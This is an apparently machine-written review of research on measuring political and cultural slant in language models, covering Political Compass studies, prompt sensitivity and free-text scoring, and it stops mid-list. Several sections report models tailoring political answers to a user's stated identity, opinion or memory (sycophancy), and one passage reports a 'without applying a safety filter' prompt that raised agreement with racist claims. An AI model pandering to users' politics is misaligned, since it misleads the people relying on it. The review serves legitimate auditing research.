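All of this evidence comes from models that had to choose among a few listed answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when models don't have to choose, and most later work in the field responds to their findings.

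Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass test, ten of which had used prompts to force a choice. They then gave ten models the test's propositions and four possible answers without telling the models to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. Of the 100 unusable answers the researchers read, only 6% were refusals. In 63% the model argued both sides, and in 22% it argued for one side without choosing an option.

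They also tried forcing the models to choose an answer, with prompts ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a plea that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model always complied. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompts included threats, and the GPT-4 models rarely complied with any of them.

Forced choice does not seem to reveal a model's true leanings in every case, although some earlier researchers defended it as a way to do so. If a model argues both sides when it can answer freely, its forced answer shows which side it picks when it has to, and that choice may reflect a weak leaning or an accident of the format. The forced answer still matters to anyone who plans to use the model this way, such as a company that wants to sort thousands of comments into "agree" and "disagree". It is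 much weaker evidence of what people will read when they ask a chatbot for its opinion.

The wording of the request mattered as well. Röttger and colleagues kept the propositions and answers the same and changed only the opening question, from "What is your opinion" to nine close equivalents. GPT-3.5's two most distant results were (−1.5, −1.9) and (−3.2, −4.4), where the first number is economic and the second social. A Mistral model's were (−3.6, −5.2) and (−6.0, −3.5). Each pair is about 3 points apart, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass website's chart for the 2020 election. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing depending on the wording.

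But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. People often and rightly cite the study as a reason to distrust compass scores, but it is also evidence that the direction of the models' lean was more stable than its size.

One explanation for the instability is that models tend to agree with any statement they are given. When Röttger and colleagues let the two models write freely, the majority answer flipped on about a third of the propositions, always from agreement to disagreement. In an example from Faulborn and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed with the compass proposition that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect society's support, and also with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. Few people would endorse both without qualification.

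Faulborn and colleagues designed their own test so that a model's answers would cancel out if it agreed with everything. For each of 89 statements, they wrote a paraphrase and a version with the opposite political meaning. They combined these with ten ways of asking and collected 88,110 responses. The instruction-trained models still leaned left, and no model was clearly on the right. But GPT-4 was close to the centre, and GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the compass than on the World Values Survey. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the difference to the compass's loaded propositions and to some irrelevant ones, including one about astrology.

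Sakhawat and colleagues' results at first seem to refute those of Röttger and colleagues. They gave seven models ten opening phrases adapted from the earlier study and found that the choice of phrase explained less than 2% of the variation in scores on any axis, while differences between models explained more than 90%.

These percentages depend on how far apart the models are, though. On the compass's economic axis, differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variation. If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the remaining 3.1% would still correspond to a typical shift of about half a point. The share for phrasing also includes only effects common to all the models, so a phrase that pushed one model left and another equally far right would add nothing to it.

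Half a point is still much less than 3. Part of the difference is that Röttger and colleagues reported the gap between the two most distant of ten wordings, whereas a variance reflects how far a typical wording is from the average. They also set the sampling randomness to zero. At that setting, if a model is split 51% to 49% between agreeing and disagreeing, a trivial change of wording can reverse its answer completely. Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the randomness in their own models made the answers look more decided but also more sensitive to the prompt. Newer models may also be steadier, as Röttger and colleagues thought likely.

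### Language, answer order and answer mode

Debevc and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 300 set-ups that combined 14 languages with different instructions, answer labels and orders of the options. The larger models leaned left-libertarian on average, in line with the earlier studies. But changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the other choices also affected the results.

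Some of these effects arise because language models often favour the first option in a list, or a particular letter, which has nothing to do with politics. A model that always chose the first option on the compass, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on economics and 4.36 points towards authoritarian because of how the propositions happen to be worded. Debevc and colleagues removed this artefact by reversing the order of the answers, the order of the labels, and both, then averaging the results.

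After this correction, a model whose answers don't depend on the propositions ends up at (0, 0), the same score as a perfect centrist. The smallest Gemma model ended up there, and Debevc and colleagues found that half of its individual answers pointed left and half pointed right, as if chosen at random. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of the economic answers pointed left and 70% of the social ones pointed in the libertarian direction. The larger models in Exler and colleagues' study may therefore score further left partly because they understand the questions better, and not only because they hold more left-wing positions.

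How the model answers can matter more than any of this. In the main experiment, Debevc and colleagues read the probabilities of the four options directly, without having the model write anything. In a second experiment, in English only, the model wrote a reply and then classified it. When the Qwen models also used their "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before replying, they scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than under the direct method. Only 12 set-ups per model matched exactly across the two experiments, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Without the thinking mode, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance.

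Some wordings can also change the task. One prompt in the study told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the written replies, this prompt raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a scale with three steps from end to end. An auditor who used only this prompt could have reported alarming results for a model that rejects the proposition under ordinary conditions.

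### Questionnaires about culture

Researchers use the same methods to ask which country's values a model resembles. The most common source for comparison is the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, family, work and government for decades. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and translations into over 50 languages. The other main source is a questionnaire from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which uses 24 questions to score countries on six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism and the acceptance of unequal power.

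In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls to a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model's answers were often more one-sided than any country's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

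Telling the model to answer like someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's, but sometimes produced a caricature. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%. Only about 31% of Russians choose that answer, roughly the same share as in the United States.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found too little difference between countries rather than too much. The models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle on almost all of the six cultural dimensions, far from the survey results. Such a model can look well aligned with a country simply because that country is also near the middle.

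A model doesn't always take on the values of the people whose language it is using. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers stayed closer to American, Canadian and European opinion than to that of the languages' speakers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, however, found that using a country's own language usually improved the match.

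Clearer evidence shows that language changes the answers in some way. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the F-scale, 30 statements that psychologists devised in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes. Every model scored higher in Mandarin than in English, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. On the scale of 1 to 6, the highest score was 3.86, from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in Mandarin, which is about the average for people in the 1950s. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.89 in English.

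The models may have absorbed Chinese political attitudes from Chinese text, but the experiment didn't compare them with Mandarin speakers, and a translated statement can be easier to agree with than the original. Debevc and colleagues found that switching languages shifted their models' scores but left their relative positions intact. A model told to play a left-libertarian stayed closer to that corner than to the opposite one in every language, and Slovenian shifted the scores about as much as French. They suspect that the models apply one set of political concepts in all languages, with some drift due to translation. To separate language from culture, an auditor could ask the questions in one language on behalf of several countries, for example in Spanish for Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

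### When the format creates the culture

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pose the most serious challenge to cultural audits in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions for which they had human answers from 15 countries. They then made two changes that shouldn't matter, reversing the order of the options and asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. When that happens, a finding that a model answers like a Brazilian and not like a German may reflect only the order in which the auditor listed the options.

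Khan and colleagues also tested whether prompts could make the models represent a given country. Even with prompts optimised on half of the questions and answers, the models' answers differed from people's answers, on average, almost twice as much as the answers of people in different countries differed from one another. For example, Germans' answers would have predicted Nigerians' answers better than the answers of a model prompted to answer as a Nigerian.

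Khan and colleagues tested a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, placing American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between saving people from one country and saving people from another. Khan and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 11 countries, using a four-point scale without a neutral option, and also found a ranking. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time, and the ranking disappeared.

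This shows that the ranking was not evidence of a firm preference, though it may still be meaningful. Khan and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first country wouldn't produce a consistent ranking. GPT-4o may have a slight lean that appears only when it can't give a neutral answer, or it may have learned to answer "no preference" whenever a question looks sensitive. Readers need to know both results, because the forced ranking comes from a situation that a chatbot will rarely meet, and the neutral answer doesn't rule out unequal treatment in other tasks.

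Adding a neutral option doesn't always change the result. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues added one to the F-scale and found no significant difference in the scores. Testing this routinely makes sense because the effect can't be known in advance.

Khan and colleagues also tested how far a result on one cultural dimension extends to others. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six Hofstede dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from only one or two. The results were little better than chance for both the models' answers and people's. A model that matches Japan on individualism could therefore differ from it on almost all the other dimensions.

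### What a score can support

The larger instruction-trained models show a left-of-centre tendency on questions with fixed answers that is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test. It appears in abstract quizzes, voter surveys and parliamentary motions, and it persists when statements are paraphrased or reversed and when the answer options are reversed. No finding about the models' cultural leanings is as well supported. Durmus and colleagues reported a resemblance to Western opinion in one model from 2023, and finer claims about which country a model resembles often rest on differences no larger than those formatting alone can produce.

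Even for political tendency, direction is easier to measure than strength. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 21% of the economic propositions, down from 61%. But the share of left-leaning answers to those propositions fell only from 71% to 64%, so the model expressed much the same views more mildly.

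Giving the model a role with a definite ideology had a much larger effect. The second-largest Gemma model averaged −2.73 on the economic axis by default, −7.42 when told to answer as a Marxist and +6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire. A company that writes its own system prompt can therefore shift the model's score by much more than the size of its default lean, deliberately or not. Such a company can use the default score as a starting point for its own tests.

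Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which are limited to the conditions of the test. "Gemma leans left" is too broad. Another auditor could check the claim that "across 300 set-ups in 14 languages, with forced answers and no assigned role, this version of Gemma averaged −2.73 on the compass's economic axis." She would also want to know how much the score varied between set-ups. Khan and colleagues suggest that researchers register their protocol before they begin, as many social scientists do, because there are so many defensible formats that someone could find one that gives the answer they want.

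A claim about how a model answers a questionnaire may not hold for its other work. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models label the political bias of 1,063 news articles, and found that a model's position on the quizzes did not significantly predict its labeling errors. A newspaper that wants to use a model to sort articles by political slant would learn more from testing it on a few hundred articles than from giving it the Political Compass.

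## Experiments that vary who is asking

Auditors who give a model a questionnaire rarely say who they are, but people who use chatbots often leave clues. They mention a job or a church, complain about a politician, or write "illegal immigrants" rather than "undocumented migrants". If a model adapts its answers to such clues, its score on an anonymous questionnaire describes how it responds to only one kind of user, and the auditor still has to test how much its answers would change for others.

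### One sentence before the question

Törnberg and Schimmel ran the most direct test of this in April 2026. They gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) three sets of questions with no introduction. These were the Political Compass, a 25-question Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. All six models leaned left on all three. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divide the American parties, adding only a sentence about the asker before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The experiment produced 30,990 responses in total.

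| Sentence before the question | Survey questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| From a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| From a conservative Republican | 14–43% |
| From a university researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of "none" |

The conservative sentence also moved five of the six models into the right half of the Political Compass. GPT-4o stayed on the left, but its score went from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to +2. Introducing the asker as a researcher at a conservative or a progressive think tank had similar but weaker effects.

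The models' answers clearly depend on who is asking, but it is less clear why the conservative sentence changed them so much more than the progressive one did, or what the answers to an unidentified asker represent.

### Why the progressive sentence did so little

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved eight times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one, measured by the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters. The ratio is closer to three when counting questions instead, as in the table.

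Some of the remaining difference is a ceiling effect. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 75% of the questions can gain at most 25 percentage points, but it can lose 75. The effects of the two sentences look much more alike as shares of the maximum possible shift. The progressive sentence produced roughly half of that maximum, and the conservative one produced between 40% and 80%, depending on the model.

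The distance measure can also hide movement to the left. Suppose 40% of Democrats strongly agree with a left-wing statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. A model that always answers "agree" is 0.27 away from that spread, and one that always answers "strongly agree" is 0.33 away. If the progressive sentence moves a model from "agree" to "strongly agree", the model has moved left, but its measured distance from Democrats has grown. Over four runs of the experiment, Törnberg and Schimmel found that the progressive sentence changed the models' distance from Democrats by an average of 0.000, so a ratio with that change as its denominator doesn't mean much.

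They also found that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They interpret this as evidence that the models accommodate the asker rather than hold a fixed ideology. But the correlation is based on six models, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

Even a firm correlation would have another possible explanation. A model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. If all six models did that, they would end up at roughly the same position, and the model that started furthest left would have moved the furthest. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that ideologically committed models should resist such an instruction, but a model can have a strong default and still be good at playing roles. They accept that some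 instruction-following almost certainly contributes.

### What a model assumes about a nameless asker

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default lean is itself partly sycophancy. They took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. The progressive introduction raised the Democratic figure only to 87%, while the conservative one cut it to 19%. On this view, the models assume an anonymous questionnaire comes from someone who wants left-wing answers, and answer accordingly.

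The models' own answers could also have shaped their guesses about what the asker expected, since they gave both in a single reply. A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct may assume that a researcher wants to hear the correct answer. In a separate test, the models rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). That is almost exactly the midpoint, so left-wing answers would be an odd way to flatter the asker.

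Törnberg and Schimmel provide better evidence in a further experiment, which they call exploratory. They introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree who had received the survey by post, or a student doing civics homework. If the lean came mainly from tailoring answers to a presumed academic, the retiree should have received noticeably less left-wing answers. But describing the asker as a retiree changed the models' average distance from Democrats by only 0.032, and as an ordinary American by 0.035, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. The student description made almost no difference. GPT-5 was the most sensitive, shifting by 0.14 for the ordinary American, but it shifted by 0.64 for the conservative.

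Most plausibly, these models have a real left-leaning default that holds across a range of askers who don't state their politics, but changes a lot when the asker says she is a conservative.

Models may also recognise from the multiple-choice format that they are being tested. When they took the unnamed asker for a researcher or pollster, 91% of their descriptions cited that format. Telling the models that an AI auditor was asking made little difference, but they may already have assumed they were being tested, so this doesn't show that recognition is harmless. To find out whether it is, an auditor would have to raise the same issues in a form that doesn't look like a test.

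### Wording, identity and opinion

People can reveal their politics through the terms they use. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested how this affects the answers of ten models on political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and scored the answers on a five-point scale. Answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average. Changing the term reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models.

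Building an assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. One version might mention pressure on public services before asking about immigration policy, and the other might mention economic growth. Not all of this effect is sycophancy, since a model that discusses public services may simply be answering a question that mentioned them.

These wording changes moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline in the direction liberal users also moved them, and 0.23 points in the opposite direction. Törnberg and Schimmel found the reverse imbalance. The comparison with the baseline is rough, because the baseline used only multiple-choice questions and many of the reworded questions asked for free text. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that models are generally easier to push to the right.

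Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied what they told the models about the user's race, gender, age, education and politics. By one standard measure, the user's stated ideology accounted for 10% to 37% of the variation in a model's answers, and no other attribute accounted for more than 2%. Telling a model only that a user is a 60-year-old man without a degree will therefore probably not change the political slant of its answers much.

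But richer descriptions can have large effects. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's political identity from that of a stated opinion. They had 13 models comment on 450 short news items about policy disputes. Some prompts only described the user as a member of one of nine political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives", some only gave a first-person opinion on the item, and some did both. Three model judges scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

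All 13 models moved towards the politics that the group label suggested, but the models that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions (rank correlation −0.76). The scores of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, differed by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing labels. Yet it moved against users' stated opinions, replying 5.2 points further right to left-wing opinions than to right-wing ones. Llama 3.3 70B showed a gap of 4.6 points for labels and 10.3 for opinions. An auditor who tested Kimi only with stated opinions would have concluded that it wasn't sycophantic.

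Labels and opinions together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and sometimes the label outweighed the opinion. When a user labeled a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's answer moved 6.9 points to the right. Such an answer fits a stereotype of her group but doesn't flatter her, since she has just disagreed with it.

The sizes of these shifts are uncertain. The judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings in a check of 100 responses. The prompt also said that the answer was for a user with the given background, which could reasonably be read as a request to tailor it.

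### Longer conversations

A single prompt is a poor substitute for a conversation, where the user's politics emerge gradually and the user can push back. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a language model play American users and argue with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. Each simulated user had one of five political outlooks, from far left to far right, but never named it. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved closer to the user's initial view.

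That figure probably overstates what happens in ordinary use. The simulated users were told to persuade the chatbot, and one measure of agreement was whether they thought they had succeeded. Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling for a different reason: their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do.

The chatbots' answers varied much less with the user on some factual questions. After each conversation, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly said no to 60–70% of the far-right users and to more than 85% of the centrists and liberals. But when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no in nearly every conversation, whatever the user's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the election question left more room to hedge, for instance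 by mentioning "concerns" before denying the claim.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used scripts instead of improvised arguments, which makes the comparison between users cleaner. In each of 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT mirrored every kind of user, Grok mirrored only conservatives, and Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users, though it didn't adopt their views, and almost never with others. Five of the six systems took the same position with every user on climate change and Nazism.

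As a control, Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza, and every system accommodated the user. Gemma and Claude can therefore mirror their users, and their tendency not to do so on abortion is specific to that subject. Sycophancy when a model is forced to pick a letter is a weak predictor of what it will do when it can decline to take a side.

### What happened in people's own accounts

All these experiments used invented users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers that used real users. In the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote through each person's own account. It asked every question twice with ChatGPT's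 memory on, which let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, and twice with memory off.

ChatGPT's answers also vary by chance. Asking twice let the researchers account for this by comparing the gap between a memory-on answer and a memory-off answer with the gap between two memory-off answers. Two model judges rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

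Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the usual gap between two answers, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, both with memory on. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab notice of the same title, also reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The Princeton team describes all these results as preliminary.

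A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points here, so memory would produce a gap of about 0.17 points between a Democrat and a Republican, or 3% of the scale. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, the gap between liberal and conservative users was 15% to 37% of the scale used there. The scales and questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap at least five times as large.

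One reason for the difference may be that ChatGPT can't always infer a user's politics. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then had two models infer each student's political views from the conversations. The students rated the inferences as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 71% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The models' explanations of political topics reflected a student's views more closely only when the inference was right, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. If ChatGPT could infer the politics of only half of the Princeton participants, the average effect would be half as large as the effect on those participants, which would explain only part of the fivefold difference.

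The clue's position probably matters too. A user who announces her party just before asking a question implies that it is relevant to the answer, whereas a remembered remark about a political rally is one detail among many. The task was also different. A question about where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corruption gives a model less room to accommodate the user than an instruction to agree or disagree with a policy.

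Turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous. The Princeton team notes that models can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and some usage data. If these details already affect the answers, comparing memory on with memory off will understate total personalisation.

The audit can't show how much each of these reasons contributes. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a more controlled design that keeps the question and the available search results fixed and changes only the contents of an AI agent's memory, such as the user's party, favourite publisher or distrust of mainstream media. This would separate the effect of memory from that of changes in the search results, but it doesn't use the real accounts that make the Princeton audit valuable.

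A small average shift may also hide large effects on a few people. With memory off, one Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that the judges scored 0. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. If about one answer in 40 moved by three points and the rest didn't move, the average shift would be roughly what the researchers found.

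### Mapping slant across users

Auditors should therefore measure slant for a range of realistic users. If $s_u$ is the slant that users of type $u$ receive and $w_u$ is their share of all users, the product's average slant is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_u w_u s_u.$$

Suppose a chatbot scores −0.4 for people who reveal nothing about their politics, −0.5 for those who reveal that they are progressive and +0.4 for those who reveal that they are conservative. If 10% of users reveal their politics, split evenly between the two groups, the average is about −0.37, close to the anonymous score. If half do, with the same even split, the average is about −0.23. A different chatbot could have the same average by giving everyone answers that score −0.23, but conservatives would get very different answers from the two chatbots. Auditors should therefore publish the separate scores as well as the average.

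Declaring a party in the prompt is a useful stress test because it shows how much a model's answers can change, but it reveals little about how often they do. To estimate that, auditors need the clues that users actually leave in their wording, small talk and stored memories, and an estimate of how common each clue is so they can weight the results. The Princeton audit got both by recruiting real users, though only from five states and one product.

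Auditors also need to repeat these experiments when the model changes. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. An auditor who asked only anonymous questions could have missed the change.

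## Open-ended writing and how its slant is scored

Voters ask chatbots to explain an issue, draft a letter to a newspaper or write a post, and rarely to rate their agreement with a policy on a four-point scale. Any slant in the resulting text lies in the arguments it includes and its wording. Such requests also look less like a test than a questionnaire does. But auditors have to convert the text into a number, and their different methods can rank the same companies' models in opposite orders.

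### From essays to an average

In a free-text audit, the auditor usually picks a set of issues and a set of realistic writing tasks, has the model write a text for every combination, scores each text, and averages the scores.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, did this on a large scale shortly before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 proposals, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", from three Swedish voting-advice questionnaires and added ten of their own. They also translated 77 writing-task templates from IssueBench, which were drawn from real requests to chatbots and ranged from policy briefs to Instagram captions. They paired every proposal with every template in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. This produced 24,717 prompts, which they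 gave to six models for a total of 148,302 responses.

A model judge then labelled each response. A text with arguments only in favour of the proposal counted as +2, one mostly in favour as +1, a balanced or neutral one as 0, and texts against it as −1 or −2. Refusals had a separate label and did not enter the average. On a proposal to introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and it refused three times. Its position was therefore

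$$\frac{2(11) + 1 - 17 - 2(20)}{74} = -0.46.$$

The other five models averaged +0.83.

Half of Grok's texts opposed the proposal, a third were balanced and a sixth supported it, but someone who saw only the average of −0.46 would probably imagine mildly critical texts. In the extreme case, one model writes 50 texts that score +2 and 50 that score −2, while another writes 100 balanced texts. Both average zero, but everyone who uses the first model gets one-sided text. The standard deviation of the scores (2 for the first model and 0 for the second) or a count of texts in each category would reveal the difference.

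Averaging across issues can hide just as much. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported the Swedish results, but the five models didn't all reach the middle in the same way. With neutral prompts, OpenAI's GPT mostly wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. DeepSeek did so on only 11, and on 38 issues most of its texts argued only for the proposal. Those proposals came from both left and right, so DeepSeek still ended up about as close to the centre parties as GPT did.

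Bruinsma and colleagues coded each party's position on each proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and measured closeness by averaging the gaps between the model's positions and the party's. The Social Democrats came out closest to all six models, at 1.45 to 1.52 points, though no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after a correction for the number of comparisons. Because no party's position can be coded as 0, a model that wrote only balanced texts would be 1 point away from a party on issues where the party had a mild opinion and 2 points away where it had a strong one. The model would therefore be closest to the party with the fewest strong opinions, whatever that party's views were.

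The wording of the prompts probably also raised the scores. No model argued mainly against any of the 107 proposals when the prompt was neutral. The five models other than Grok supported a third legal gender, but they also supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, by 0.79 points on average. This looks like the tendency to agree with any statement, which also distorts questionnaires. The prompts may have encouraged it, since the paper's English example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

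Comparisons between models are safer because all six received the same prompts, and Grok stands out. It scored +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, against −0.03 for the others, and +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Its texts were also more favourable to deporting dual citizens and imprisoning children. In the university's announcement, Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. That may well be right, but the texts show only that Grok differs from the other models.

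Users can easily override these defaults. When a prompt described the proposal as a good idea, the models argued for it 83% to 93% of the time. When a prompt described it as a bad idea, they argued against it at least 97% of the time.

### Essays in place of answers

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2024), in *PRISM*, used essays to get around models' reluctance to state opinions. They asked 21 models to write an essay about each of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass test, had a judge rate how far each essay agreed with its proposition, and scored the ratings as answers to the test. They repeated this with the models playing each of eight extreme political roles, for a total of 11,718 essays.

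Most of the models again scored as economically left and socially liberal. The essay scores correlated well with scores from direct questions on the economic axis (0.83) and less well on the social one (0.56). This supports the questionnaire results, since the models didn't have to pick an option when writing essays.

Refusals fell from 13% with direct questions to 1% with essays. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi conclude that essays give a more accurate estimate of a model's leanings, but their figures for individual models suggest that the two methods measure somewhat different things. Claude 2.1 refused 83% of the direct questions. It wrote nearly all the essays, and 52% of them were neutral, so the essays mostly replaced its refusals with balanced text. GPT-3.5 never gave a neutral answer to a direct question, but 29% of its essays were neutral. (The paper gives the average for neutral essays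 as 6%, but its figures for the 21 models average about 10%, slightly more than the 9% for direct questions.)

Assigning roles shows the range of views a user can obtain from a model, which a default score leaves out. When told to adopt different politics, GPT-4o produced essays across much of the political compass, while the position of Llama 2's essays barely changed. Two models with the same default score could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a student who has to argue the other side in a debate.

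### The vocabulary of Congress

Essays can also be slanted in their choice of words, which a judge of overall stance may miss. Rozado (2025) measured this with a method that economists had used on newspapers, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. American politicians on the left say "estate tax" where those on the right say "death tax", and newspapers tend to use the terms of the side they favour. Rozado compiled 1,000 two-word terms typical of Democrats in Congress and 1,000 typical of Republicans. He then had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and compared how often they used terms from each list.

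The comparison relies on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of word frequencies are identical and grows as they differ. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of term $i$ in two bodies of text, and $m_i$ is the average of the two shares, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

Suppose there were only two terms, and Democrats used "estate tax" 80% of the time and "death tax" 20%, while Republicans did the reverse. A model that uses "estate tax" 70% of the time has a divergence of 0.01 from Democrats and 0.19 from Republicans. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.18, and the negative sign means that the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'.

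Every chatbot model in the study scored on the Democratic side. To check the method, Rozado applied the lists to a million articles from 48 news outlets and found a correlation of 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. The lists therefore seem good at ordering texts from left to right. They may be worse at locating the political center, because the correlation would be the same if every outlet's score shifted left by the same amount.

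There is some reason to suspect such a shift. RightwingGPT, a model trained to lean right, used Republican terms only slightly more than Democratic ones. Rozado notes that phrases from the Democratic list, such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence", may be more common in everyday English than "balanced budget" or "fiscal year". If so, politically neutral writing would score as leaning Democratic.

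Rozado added three other measures: a judge's labels for the policy recommendations, the warmth of the models' writing about 290 public figures, and conventional political quizzes. All three put the chatbots left of centre. He then standardised the four results and averaged them to rank the models. An early version of Grok ranked among the least slanted, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o among the most. Standardising sets the average of the tested models to zero, so the combined score can rank them but can't measure how far any of them is from neutral.

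### Two tests by AI companies

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A charged liberal question about immigration includes the phrase "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart begins "Our country is being invaded".

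The judge, a version of GPT-5, looks for five faults, which OpenAI calls axes of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
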